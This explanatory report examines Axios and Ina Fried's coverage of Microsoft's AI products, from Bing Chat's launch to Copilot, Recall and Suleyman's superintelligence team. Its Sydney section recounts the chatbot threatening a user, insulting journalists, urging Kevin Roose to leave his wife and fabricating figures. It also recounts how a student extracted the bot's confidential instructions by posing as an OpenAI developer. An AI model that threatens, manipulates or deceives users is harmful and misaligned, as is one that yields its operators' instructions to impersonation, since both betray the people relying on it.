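# Ina Fried's reporting on Microsoft's AI push: Bing Chat, Copilot and the OpenAI partnership

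## Ina Fried and her coverage of Microsoft

Ina Fried is an American technology journalist and the chief technology correspondent of Axios, a news company that publishes short news articles and email newsletters. She has covered Microsoft on and off since the early 2000s. Since 2023, she and her Axios colleagues have followed the company's push into artificial intelligence, including Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and the AI assistants it sells under the name Copilot. Both depend on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019.

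### From CNET to Axios

Fried's early jobs were at a business paper and a daily paper in Orange County and at Bridge News, where she covered computer chips. She then moved to CNET, a technology news site, where her subjects included Microsoft and Apple, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ina Turpen Fried*. She joined CNET in May 2000 and left in 2010 for All Things Digital, a technology site that later became Recode (Roush, 2017, *Axios Media hires Ina Fried as chief tech correspondent*). At All Things Digital and Recode she mainly covered mobile phones, so Microsoft became an occasional subject rather than a regular beat. Axios hired her in January 2017.

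In June 2008, Fried interviewed Bill Gates in Redmond for CNET, a week before he gave up full-time work at Microsoft for his foundation, a move he had announced two years earlier in Microsoft's *Bill Gates*. Fried (2008) printed the conversation at length, as questions and answers. Gates told her that Microsoft had once talked about combining with Lotus, a rival software maker, and that IBM had invited Microsoft to the launch of its first PC and then withdrawn the invitation. Other outlets picked up these anecdotes, including Infopackets in *Gates Speaks Out In Farewell Week*.

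Her questions about the business remain more relevant. She asked Gates whether Microsoft would fade as IBM had, whether the bigger threat was Google itself or the economics of search advertising, and whether he was relieved or disappointed that a bid for Yahoo had failed. Gates answered that only one company still had the staying power to challenge Google, plainly meaning Microsoft. He added that the strategy would work only if people came to see Microsoft's search as better in important respects. Search was also the only product group for which he had already scheduled time after his departure.

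The other story concerned the "Mojave Experiment", a marketing campaign to repair the reputation of Windows Vista. Microsoft filmed people with a low opinion of Vista as they tried what they thought was a new operating system called Mojave, then told them it was Vista. Fried's story opened by suggesting that Vista's sceptics were Microsoft's best weapon, and a Microsoft employee approvingly quoted that opening in the company blog post *Got Mojave*. Later in the story, Fried pointed out that the people on film never had to install Vista or connect it to their home networks, which were the source of much of the trouble with Vista.

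### Search, language models and the turn to OpenAI

Less than a year after the Gates interview, Microsoft relaunched its search engine as Bing, starting from a distant third place. RCPmag's *Microsoft's Bing Search Engine Unveiled* (2009) reported estimates that Google had 64 percent of the search market that April, Yahoo 20 percent and Microsoft about eight percent. Then-chief executive Steve Ballmer promised heavy investment, but Bing never came near Google. By the early 2020s a slightly better list of links was unlikely to change that, but language models offered Microsoft a different kind of product.

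A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Engineers train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting the numbers so that the model gives the actual next word (or fragment of a word) a higher probability. To write, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. A model with only this training will continue any text in any voice, so developers train it further on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers until it mostly replies like a helpful assistant.

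A chatbot is a product built around such a model. Each time a user sends a message, the software gives the model the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model generates a reply. The model produces probable text, which can be false, so a chatbot may state an error as fluently as a fact. A search company can reduce these errors by running a web search first and adding the results to the model's input, though the model may still garble them. Because the input also includes the conversation, a long or strange exchange can make the model reply in a different manner from the one its developers trained it to use.

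OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and showed how many people wanted to ask a machine questions in ordinary sentences. Microsoft already had a stake in OpenAI and access to its models. It also had less to lose than Google, which earned most of its money from advertisements and risked losing some of that income if direct answers replaced the links beside them. A search engine that answered in prose was Microsoft's first plausible way in years to meet the condition Gates had set.

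### How Axios presents a story

When she joined Axios, Fried described its idea as "short and smart", in remarks that Roush reproduced. She said this meant explaining why a development matters, not dumbing it down. The house format follows from that aim. A story opens with a sentence or two of news, followed by a short paragraph labeled "Why it matters". The rest is mostly bullet points under further labels: "Driving the news" for the event behind the story, "What they're saying" for quotations, "Yes, but" or "Reality check" for the counter-evidence, and "Bottom line" for the close. In March 2026, her Axios author profile, *Ina Fried*, listed recent stories with reading times of one or two minutes.

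The labels help in covering a company as practised in publicity as Microsoft, because they give the objection a regular place where a reader in a hurry will see it. In the Mojave story, the equivalent sentence was deep in the text. But the format leaves little room to show how a reporter questioned a source or checked a claim. In Fried's interview with Gates, readers could see each question and judge whether he had answered it, while an Axios story usually quotes a sentence or two without the question that prompted them.

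Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (17 August 2026) is a typical example. It compares what several companies do with the things people tell their chatbots, and quotes one outside expert, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. It describes the companies' positions by paraphrasing their own statements. Meta, for example, says that it does not use conversations about health, politics or religion to personalise advertisements, but the article gives no evidence either way on whether Meta keeps this promise. The same limit applies whenever Axios relays a promise from Microsoft.

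Axios AI+ is a daily newsletter on AI that Fried writes with colleagues. Each edition takes four or five minutes to read and has several stories as numbered items, plus a list of very short ones under the heading "Training data". Its strength is that Fried can return to a subject the next morning or run a series over several weeks, as she did in 2024 when Axios went company by company through the customer data that AI developers use for training. A single edition includes little of a subject's history.

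She also hosts the Axios AI+ Summit conferences, where she interviews executives on stage. She can follow up immediately, and their answers are on the record before an audience. But the executives decide how much to answer, and an outsider who might dispute their answers is rarely there with them. These interviews are good evidence of what a company wanted to say on a given day, but other evidence is needed to show what its products did afterwards.

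This report credits a story to Fried only where a byline, a newsletter or the text itself names her, and credits other stories without a byline to Axios. Axios prints a name beside each story on its website, as it does for Nathan Bomey and Neil Irwin in *Technology* (2026), its list of technology stories for 16 October, but many stored copies have lost that line. Fried is also one of several people at Axios who cover AI. *Mills to cover AI for Axios* (Roush, 2026) reported that Madison Mills had become co-author of AI+ and that the policy reporters Ashley Gold and Maria Curi covered AI as well.

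### What Fried has said about AI and her job

Fried keeps most of her opinions out of her news stories but gives them more freely when interviewed. In November 2025 she was a guest on *In AI We Trust?*, a podcast from the organisation EqualAI. According to EqualAI's *Axios Chief Technology Correspondent Ina Fried on AI*, she and the host, Miriam Vogel, compared AI with earlier technological upheavals and discussed its effect on jobs, including her own, and how complicated it is to build AI into the way people already work.

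Fried made her fullest statement about technology and AI in an interview with Rana el Kaliouby, an AI entrepreneur and investor. Masters of Scale's *We read the AI fine print, so you don’t have to* contains the full interview. The occasion was the third round of "What They Know About You", a series on companies' use of personal data that Fried began in 2019, revived in 2024 and resumed in August 2026. She said that she loves technology and considers it "a mixed bag", and that AI is the biggest change of our lifetime, with correspondingly large benefits and harms.

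She also explained her method, which starts with a company's privacy policy. She reads the policy as a sign of how far the company could go in using data, though it may never use all the data it claims. She then asks the company whether the policy would allow specific situations. Promises that go beyond the law do not reassure her much, because policies, chief executives and economic pressures all change. She pointed out that even Anthropic's pledge to keep advertising out of its chatbot, Claude, which she considers significant, is not legally binding.

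Fried worries about how advertising changes the incentives of chatbot companies. Early chatbots were meant only to help their users, but once advertisers pay for a chatbot, the company has a second customer and a motive to keep people talking longer. She fears the consequences especially for teenagers and people with mental health problems. She would like laws that set outer limits, and she doubts that most consumers will protect themselves, since they tend to care about privacy in short bursts and then give it away for "three magic beans".

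The August 2026 Axios story covers the same ground and shows how much opinion she or her editors allow in her reporting. It reports that few rules directly govern the use of intimate conversations to persuade people, while in the interview she said she wants such rules. Axios described Meta's claim to user data as far broader than Apple's, then listed Meta's exceptions, including a private chat mode. Fried told el Kaliouby that Meta AI had been "largely a nonstarter" for her outside limited testing, although she approved of the private mode. The story ends with a mild position that few of the companies would dispute in public, that consumers deserve to understand the bargain before they start talking.

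Independent research supports her on the central fact. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the policies of six American developers and found that all six use people's chats to train their models by default. Most let users opt out, but some offered no way to do so. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* lists Microsoft, with Copilot, among the six.

In the interview, Fried also acknowledged that the media have a natural bias toward big companies, and that it gets worse when the underlying models change quickly, because reporters who must keep up with a handful of developers have less attention left for anyone else.

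### Axios' deal with OpenAI

Fried's employer, Axios, has a commercial relationship with OpenAI, one of the companies she covers. On 15 January 2025 Axios (2025) announced a three-year agreement under which OpenAI would pay for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT would draw on Axios' journalism to answer questions, with attribution and links, and Axios could use OpenAI's technology to build its own products. OpenAI had signed deals with many publishers by then but had never funded newsrooms directly, according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025).

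The arrangement has since grown. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026) reported that thirteen newsletters had received start-up money from OpenAI, that OpenAI may train its models on Axios' free published stories, and that it gives Axios staff free credits for its business tools. Neither side would disclose the sum, or whether the contract stops Axios from suing OpenAI. Fried uses a business version of ChatGPT and told el Kaliouby she had set up a project in it for the data series.

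Jim VandeHei, Axios' chief executive, defends the deal as an ordinary sale in which a publisher accepts a fair price for its content. He had earlier complained about publishers who beg technology companies for money. Asked about conflicts of interest, he told the Columbia Journalism Review that the contract doesn't mention editorial independence because both sides took it for granted, and that readers can judge whether the coverage is biased. Matt Pearce of Rebuild Local News, a coalition that represents thousands of newsrooms, objected that a private deal helps the publisher that signs it but not the rest of the industry.

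VandeHei's appeal to readers would be stronger if Axios told them about the deal more often. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Axios omits it from most stories about OpenAI and mentions it only in those about media deals. The magazine identified no story that the money had changed, and noted that Axios has reported damaging allegations against OpenAI, including ChatGPT's alleged role in teenage suicides. That is some evidence of independence, but every large outlet covered those allegations, and a subtler influence would show up in smaller choices of subject and emphasis.

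VandeHei began talking to AI companies in late 2023, months after Bing Chat appeared, so Axios's deal with OpenAI cannot have influenced its coverage of that launch. The deal could have influenced coverage of the renegotiation of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which took place while OpenAI was paying for Axios newsletters.

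## The Bing Chat launch and the Sydney episode, February 2023

On 31 January 2023, a week before Microsoft announced Bing Chat, Fried's newsletter led with a warning that competition to release such products could overwhelm the industry's promises to deploy AI responsibly (Axios, 2023). The newsletter was still called Axios Login, a name Fried retired in favour of Axios AI+ in the edition of 14 July 2023. One example in the January edition was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users quickly prompted into racist statements. Axios therefore knew before the launch that a chatbot could behave badly as well as get facts wrong, but its launch stories left out the risk of bad behaviour.

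### What Microsoft claimed at the launch

Microsoft presented Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waiting list. Microsoft said it ran on a new OpenAI model that was more powerful than ChatGPT, combined with the company's own search techniques under the name Prometheus. The company promised safeguards against misinformation and harmful or discriminatory content, citing its long effort to make AI systems "responsible by design", but did not discuss how the chatbot might treat users.

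Yusuf Mehdi, who ran Microsoft's consumer marketing, made the commercial case to Axios the same day. He said in *How Bing's AI reboot could shake up the search business* that half of 10 billion queries were going unanswered, "or at least without very good answers". The 10 billion is a daily total for web searches in general. The half is Microsoft's estimate, and the company did not explain how it reached that figure. Axios nonetheless opened its story by stating as fact that links or a short answer serve the other half perfectly well.

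Mehdi's answer on cost also relied on that division. An AI answer costs more than a page of links because a large model has to do a lot of computing for every reply. Mehdi said Microsoft would limit the expense by choosing which types of query to send to the AI. He added that Microsoft could be more disruptive because it was a distant challenger to Google.

Mehdi's most testable claim was that Bing Chat's answers would be more reliable than ChatGPT's because they would draw on Bing's index of the web, and that people could check them because Bing Chat would cite its sources. Axios agreed that ChatGPT could be "confidently wrong" and presented the index as a way to help with that. The story's "Yes, but" was about competition from Google.

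The main launch-day story, Axios' *Microsoft details its AI-infused Bing reboot*, warned in its "Yes, but" section that systems like ChatGPT cannot distinguish fact from fiction, make things up and cannot identify the sources of their information. Mehdi's promises, reported in the other story, addressed almost every point of that warning.

### Errors of fact

Matt O'Brien (2023), in *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron’s big day*, described asking Bing Chat the next day for the most important sports event of the past 24 hours. The chatbot replied with an account of the Super Bowl, which was still four days away. It named three songs from the half-time show and gave the Philadelphia Eagles a 31–28 win, but Kansas City won the real game.

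In the blog post *Bing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) collected more errors, including some from Microsoft's own launch demonstration. The writer Dmitri Brereton had checked the demonstration and found that Bing Chat had made up many of the figures in a comparison of the clothing companies Gap and Lululemon. For example, it gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the correct figure was $2.00. Willison also repeated a complaint that the chatbot had invented a cord for a cordless vacuum cleaner, but withdrew it when he learned that a corded version existed.

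The financial figures undermine Mehdi's claim the most, because the right numbers were in published accounts. Even with the right source text in its input, the model can generate a wrong number that looks as probable as the right one. Microsoft effectively conceded the problem in a 15 February blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*. It planned to quadruple the "grounding data", the source material it sends to the model, for questions such as those about numbers in financial reports.

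Citations had a similar weakness. When someone gave Bing Chat a link to Willison's post, it replied that the post was fiction and that Willison had made up the conversations in it. It listed three references under this false answer, two of them to Willison's own site. A reader could have found the mistake by following those links, which is the benefit Mehdi had promised, but the references could also make the answer look well supported to anyone who didn't check them.

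None of this proves that Bing Chat was less reliable than ChatGPT, which could not then look up the day's news at all. Willison's examples are striking errors, not a measured error rate. Microsoft did not publish an error rate in that post either. It reported that 71 percent of users' ratings were a "thumbs up", but people can like an answer without checking it.

### The Sydney conversations

In one of the best-known exchanges, on 12 February, a user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing Chat replied that the film had not yet come out, then insisted that the year was 2022. When the user politely corrected it, the chatbot suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, called the user unreasonable and stubborn, and finally demanded an apology, a change of subject or a fresh start "with a better attitude". Willison took the exchange from Reddit and judged it genuine because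 it resembled other examples.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had obtained the chatbot's confidential instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer. They included its code name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. Von Hagen posted the instructions online, then asked the chatbot what it honestly thought of him and whether its rules mattered more than not harming him. It searched the web, found his posts and called him a potential threat. It replied that its rules came first and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

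Bing Chat repeatedly insulted O'Brien's appearance, then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). It described itself to a Washington Post journalist as "betrayed and angry" after learning the user's profession, Prakash (2023) reported for Fortune.

On Valentine's Day, technology columnist Kevin Roose had a conversation with Sydney that made the front page. According to The New York Times' *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*, he chatted with it for two hours after a meal with his wife, and Sydney told him that it loved him and that he should leave her. Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) quotes his complaint that Sydney kept returning to love even though he told it he was happily married and tried to change the subject.

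Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, also spent about two hours with the chatbot and described how much work this took. Copying other people's prompts did not reproduce their results. He coaxed it into inventing an AI with the opposite character, which it named Venom, and then into imagining how Venom would punish another student who had exposed the name Sydney. When he later called Sydney a girl and refused to apologise, it replied that he was not a good person.

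Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* reported Roose's and Thompson's accounts on 16 February. It led with how disturbing the two men had found the chatbot, and mentioned factual mistakes, the subject of the launch-day warning, further down as background.

### How a long chat can change a model's tone

Microsoft had given its explanation in the blog post of 15 February, and Axios added it to the story in an update. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected users' tone. Microsoft thought most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

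Both causes arise because the conversation takes up a growing share of the model's input. At the first question, Microsoft's standing instructions make up most of the text. By the fifteenth, the conversation may be longer than the instructions, and the model generates words that fit all of it. If the conversation contains several unfinished topics, the model may continue the wrong one.

Tone builds up in the same way. Suppose a user asks the chatbot about its secret wishes. In the stories and online discussions the model learned from, a question like that is often followed by a confession, so the model may generate one. That confession becomes part of the input and makes another more likely. The surprised user asks about it, which adds more text on the same theme. After enough rounds, another confession would fit the conversation better than an ordinary, polite answer.

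Thompson's observations support this account. The chatbot's latest answer seemed to carry the most weight, and after a web search put a block of neutral text into the conversation, the chatbot tended to drop the Sydney personality and go back to being Bing. Willison suggested that in a long chat, Microsoft's instructions may also have fallen out of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in. Microsoft's post did not address that possibility.

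Microsoft's account fits some of the conversations better than others. Roose's conversation was long, but he was trying to leave the subject of love, so the model was not simply copying his tone. Its own earlier declarations, which stayed in the input, are a better explanation. The chatbot became openly hostile to the *Avatar* user within about a dozen messages, although the user was mild throughout. The threat against von Hagen, as Willison printed it, came in reply to a single message. Von Hagen had raised the subject of harm himself, and the web search, which had made the replies calmer in Thompson's chats, gave the model material for a quarrel.

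The company also did not explain why Bing Chat behaved this way when ChatGPT, public since November, had done nothing comparable. Willison guessed that the difference was in training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's judgments of its answers, while Microsoft might have relied mainly on written instructions, including one to be "entertaining and engaging". The leaked instructions are weak evidence for this, since a company can use both methods. Thompson passed on another theory, that the model had settled into a character common on the internet, someone clever who feels constantly disrespected. He did not know whether it was true. Under either theory, the problem would have existed before users began chats of fifteen or more questions, because of how Microsoft and OpenAI had prepared the model.

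### The limits on chat length

On 17 February Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat conversations. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reported limits of five messages per session and 50 per day. Willison found that the chatbot now also gave a stock refusal when asked about itself.

Microsoft soon loosened the restrictions. O'Brien (2023), in *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.*, reported on 22 February that Microsoft was extending the chatbot to phones. Microsoft raised the limit to six messages per session and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies. On 8 March, Mehdi announced a limit of ten messages per session and 120 per day in a tweet that ForkLog reproduced. Microsoft kept Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, available throughout, whereas it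 had withdrawn Tay in less than a day.

Short sessions were a sensible response to Microsoft's diagnosis, but they did not show whether it was right. Microsoft blocked talk about the chatbot itself at the same time, so either change could have made Bing Chat calmer. A five-message limit would not have stopped the chatbot from making a threat in reply to a single message. It also did nothing about invented figures, so Willison still would not have trusted the chatbot to summarise search results.

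### The earlier tests in India

Microsoft had received a complaint about Sydney months before the launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta posted an exchange with the chatbot on Microsoft's support forum. Steve Mollman described it in Fortune in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023). Gupta wrote that Sydney became rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed".

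Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resemble those Roose and others received. Semafor found another user on the forum asking Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product the users meant.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, had tweeted that Sydney ran in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some examples. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020, and that the lessons had helped shape the new Bing.

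The complaints undercut the defence that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had given Roose, which was that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". He may be right, but Microsoft had also tested the chatbot outside the lab, and at least one member of the public had described the behaviour on the company's own website. Microsoft failed to get complaints from its support forum to the people building the product. In April, Microsoft (2023) still described its methods for finding and reducing harms before release as "state-of-the-art".

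Later reporting made the Indian tests appear more serious. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The excerpt covers the events that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023. By Hagey's account, Microsoft had tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety committee, and Altman had not told the board. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported a similar finding, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

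Helen Toner, a board member at the time, has publicly given a less specific account that fits this. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) quoted, she said Altman had repeatedly given the board "inaccurate information" about the company's formal safety processes. She did not mention India in that remark, so the detail about the board rests on what insiders told the journalists. It is also unclear whether the chatbot that insulted Gupta ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's statement about "earlier models" describes the tests that began in 2020 and does not show which model was answering in November 2022.

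### Axios and the other journalists

The AP did the most useful early testing. The day after the launch, O'Brien asked Bing Chat a question with a checkable answer, and he reported in the same story that the chatbot had revealed the name Sydney unprompted. By 16 February, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, he was distinguishing the errors Microsoft had acknowledged in advance from the hostility nobody had been told to expect. Oddly, when Microsoft declined to comment further, he quoted the chatbot's objection to "cherry-pick[ing]" negative examples (preserved in Willison, 2023). That reply is more of the product's output and cannot substitute for an answer from the company.

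Roose published his full transcript, so readers could see how he had steered the conversation. Factual errors were no longer his main worry. Newser's *Tech Columnist Has Trouble Sleeping After Chat With Bing* quotes his fear that the technology would learn to influence people and sometimes persuade them to do harm. Thompson also thought the focus on facts was "missing the point", but he was far more cheerful. He found search a distraction from Sydney, wanted a version without the restrictions and expected some company to sell one.

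Axios summarised both men fairly and linked to Roose's transcript, but its 16 February story included no test of its own. It also repeated Microsoft's explanation about long sessions without comment, although the *Avatar* exchange was already public and fits that explanation poorly. Readers could quickly learn what had happened and what Microsoft said about it, but they had to read Willison or Thompson to judge whether Microsoft was right.

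The Login newsletter better explained why people reacted as they did. On 13 February, three days before the Sydney story, Scott Rosenberg (2023) explained the "Eliza effect" in *Axios Login*. This is the human tendency to see a mind in a program that produces conversation, and it is named after a 1966 chatbot to which users confided their feelings. A week later, Axios' *The debate over sentient machines* (2023), which VandeHei helped to research, said that ChatGPT was not sentient and warned that people could abuse its human-like conversation.

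Fried's view of the episode is hard to find. The stored copies of the three Bing stories have no byline, Rosenberg wrote the Login essay of 13 February, and Fried was on leave in the week of 20 February. Rosenberg filled in for her and returned to the subject of misinformation in *Axios Login* (21 February 2023). He quoted Microsoft's statement that it could improve the product only by having people use it, and he quoted the AI sceptic Gary Marcus on the spread of falsehoods. Marcus wrote about Gupta's complaint from India in his own newsletter the same day.

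## Copilot and what Microsoft executives told Fried about responsible AI

On 16 March 2023, a month after the Sydney conversations, Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. The assistant could draft an email or a budget, turn a Word document into a slide presentation, and summarise a meeting for people who arrived late. A new app, Business Chat, worked across a company's own data. According to Axios' *Microsoft details how AI will change its Office apps* (2023), 20 customers, eight of them in the Fortune 500, were testing the features so that Microsoft could find and fix problems.

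Axios did not name any specific problem that the tests might find. It quoted Jared Spataro, a Microsoft vice president, who said that people had "become separated from the soul of our work", and it repeated the company's claim that most people use only about 10 percent of PowerPoint's capabilities. It also reported that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had announced that week. Axios did not connect that fact to the new product, although a model that had produced made-up figures for Gap and Lululemon in a demonstration could also produce them in a budget.

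### The price and the name

On 18 July 2023, Microsoft priced Copilot at $30 per user per month. Ivana Delevska of the asset manager Spear Invest said in Axios' *Microsoft puts a price tag on AI for business* (2023) that many analysts had expected $5 to $20. She estimated that Copilot's computing cost Microsoft $2 to $5 an hour, so the monthly fee would cover six to 15 hours. The risks Axios flagged were this cost and Delevska's doubt about how much value customers would get. It mentioned data leaks only in describing Bing Chat Enterprise, a $5 version of Bing Chat with added protection for confidential business data.

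Delevska was right to be doubtful. She had projected $5 billion to $16 billion of extra revenue in the following year if 5 to 16 percent of Office users signed up. Kahn (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* that fewer than 4.5 percent of the Office suite's 450 million customers were paying for Copilot in May 2026, almost three years after the announcement.

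On 15 November 2023 Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Microsoft Copilot, saying it wanted to simplify the user experience (Microsoft, 2023). Axios mentioned the change in one bullet point at the end of *Microsoft debuts its own AI chips* (2023) and flagged no risk in it. The new name made things less simple, because a free consumer chatbot and a $30 business product now shared it. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, told Kahn that "the only thing worse than not having a copilot is having more than one," conceding that the shared name had confused people.

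### Recall

Microsoft extended the brand to hardware on 20 May 2024 with Copilot+ PCs, computers with an extra processor for running small AI models. Their main attraction was Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent screenshots. Models on the PC extract the text from the images, and Windows stores the results in a database. The user can find something seen weeks ago by typing a description of it or moving a slider back through time.

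Fried was at the event in Redmond. She probably wrote Axios' *Microsoft unveils Copilot+, a new brand for AI PCs* (2024), since it uses her photograph and includes a video of the writer trying out Recall. The story called privacy concerns "inevitable" and reported Microsoft's response that people could exclude websites and other data, that everything would stay on the PC, and that Microsoft would not train AI models on it.

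The next day, Yusuf Mehdi, who had also made the case for Bing Chat, promised that people could find almost anything they had ever seen or done on the machine. Under "Yes, but," Axios' *Microsoft promises AI will give PCs total recall* (2024) raised two inconveniences, that Recall worked on only one computer and that owners of older PCs could not have it. Neither story discussed what would happen if someone broke into the PC.

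Recall keeps its data on the PC, which addresses the worry that Microsoft might look at it. But a thief, malware or a suspicious partner who gets into the machine would find a searchable record of its owner's life. Security experts warned within weeks that Recall could expose passwords and confidential documents in this way. In early June Microsoft made Recall opt-in and added stricter login requirements. On 13 June it withdrew the feature from the PCs due in shops the following week. Axios ran at least two stories on the delay, *Microsoft delays Recall rollout following security critiques* (2024) and *Microsoft slows Recall release to test security* (2024).

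Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, testified to Congress that same day. He said cybersecurity was "more important even than the company's work on artificial intelligence" and promised to put security ahead of fast product development, including for Recall. Axios called the episode the first major test of that cultural change, and cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft had created Recall before starting its new security programme. SC Media's *Microsoft's AI Recall feature postponed to address security concerns* quotes Smith defending the design by saying that the information never leaves the PC. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft security analyst and one of Recall's main critics, congratulated the company on "finally reaching a sane conclusion".

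Microsoft had said it would test Recall with volunteers in its Windows Insider programme over the "coming weeks". The volunteers got it in December, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Rolls Recall Feature Out to General Public After Privacy Backlash*. Microsoft released it to the public on 25 April 2025, although people in the European Economic Area had to wait until later that year. By then Recall encrypted its data, asked for a fingerprint or face scan, and let users choose which apps it could record. Microsoft still labelled Recall a "preview" when it announced general availability in *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025).

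Because of the delay, Microsoft had to spend 2024 selling its AI computers on speed and battery life, Axios' *Microsoft makes delayed AI Recall feature available* (2025) reported, and the company admitted that it might have lost momentum. The delay is the best evidence that Smith meant his promise to Congress, since Microsoft gave up the computers' main selling point for almost a year. Recall is weaker evidence that Microsoft's internal checks worked, because the company presented it to the world's press without the protections it later judged necessary, and added them after outsiders complained.

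### Brad Smith's interviews

Fried had interviewed Smith about antitrust on stage at the Churchill Club, a Silicon Valley forum, in September 2019. She asked whether Microsoft's long fight with regulators had caused it to miss new technologies such as the iPhone. Smith agreed that the fight had been a distraction, because executives preparing for a deposition are not looking for the next big change in computing and may learn only a decade later what they missed. Axios' *Brad Smith discusses antitrust probe's impact on Microsoft* (2019) helps explain his later eagerness to reassure regulators about AI, though it contains no promise from him.

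He made that effort in February 2024 with a set of "AI principles" about competition and access to Microsoft's infrastructure, separate from the company's Responsible AI principles. Smith told Axios that Microsoft could not win at AI alone, and announced a partnership with Mistral, a French developer whose models Microsoft would offer to its cloud customers. Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft wanted regulators to see its investment in OpenAI as a fraction of its AI spending.

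Several of these statements can be checked, though Smith's remark that "we'll all need to succeed together" cannot. Microsoft already offered about 1,500 open-source models through its cloud by then, so programmers who rented computing from it did have a variety to choose from. Copilot users did not, because the assistant still ran only on OpenAI's models at the start of 2025, according to Kahn.

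Smith spoke to Axios again in June 2026, about AI and jobs. A co-author of Jim VandeHei's interviewed him, not Fried. Smith said the industry was frightening graduates with predictions nobody could support, and that AI would take 25 years to transform the economy, "not two-and-a-half". Anthropic had just written about the benefits of slowing AI development. Smith replied, in Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026), that a company that thinks AI is moving too fast should take its own foot off the accelerator.

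He offered no commitment from Microsoft in return, and his forecast can't be checked until about 2050. He also accused entrepreneurs of predicting quick change because it helps them raise money. That may well be true, but Microsoft has an interest too, because it sells AI to employers and benefits if their staff are calm about it.

Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, was even less specific in April 2025. In Axios' *Microsoft executive VP bets big on AI* (2025), published for the company's 50th anniversary, he said Microsoft's history of changing direction at major shifts had prepared it for the shift to AI.

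### Suleyman and "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI products and build its own models. On 6 November 2025, shortly after a new contract with OpenAI freed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence, he announced a team to do so. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance.

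He told Axios that the aim was an AI "subservient to humans" that keeps people "at the top of the food chain", and that it was remarkable anyone needed to say so. He rejected talk of a race, but said of himself and his colleagues, "We are accelerationists", adding that they wanted technology to advance as fast as possible within some constraints. He told Semafor that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be "a crazy suicide mission" (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*). Semafor reported that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

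According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), which has no byline, the main difficulty was that a safer approach could prove more expensive or less efficient than those of competitors with fewer safeguards. Suleyman admitted that this was hard to manage and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make AI more capable, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He said that it would bring performance gains and that Microsoft was pursuing it, "and we should".

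Suleyman's comments on recursive self-improvement were the most informative part of the interview. The technique is one of the most likely to make human control difficult, because people have less time to examine each version before the next arrives. He said plainly that Microsoft would use it, but he was so vague about the constraints that in 2025 there was no test for whether he was keeping his commitment to AI that is "subservient to humans."

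Suleyman said it would be "a good year or two" before the team produced frontier models, meaning models that compete with the best in the world. In June 2026 Microsoft introduced a family of its own models, including its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, according to Fortune's *Microsoft moves to remain AI's center of gravity* (2026). But only weeks earlier, Suleyman had told Kahn that catching up with the leading laboratories would take two to three years. If he meant the same thing by producing frontier models, his estimate had slipped by at least six months, and possibly by much more.

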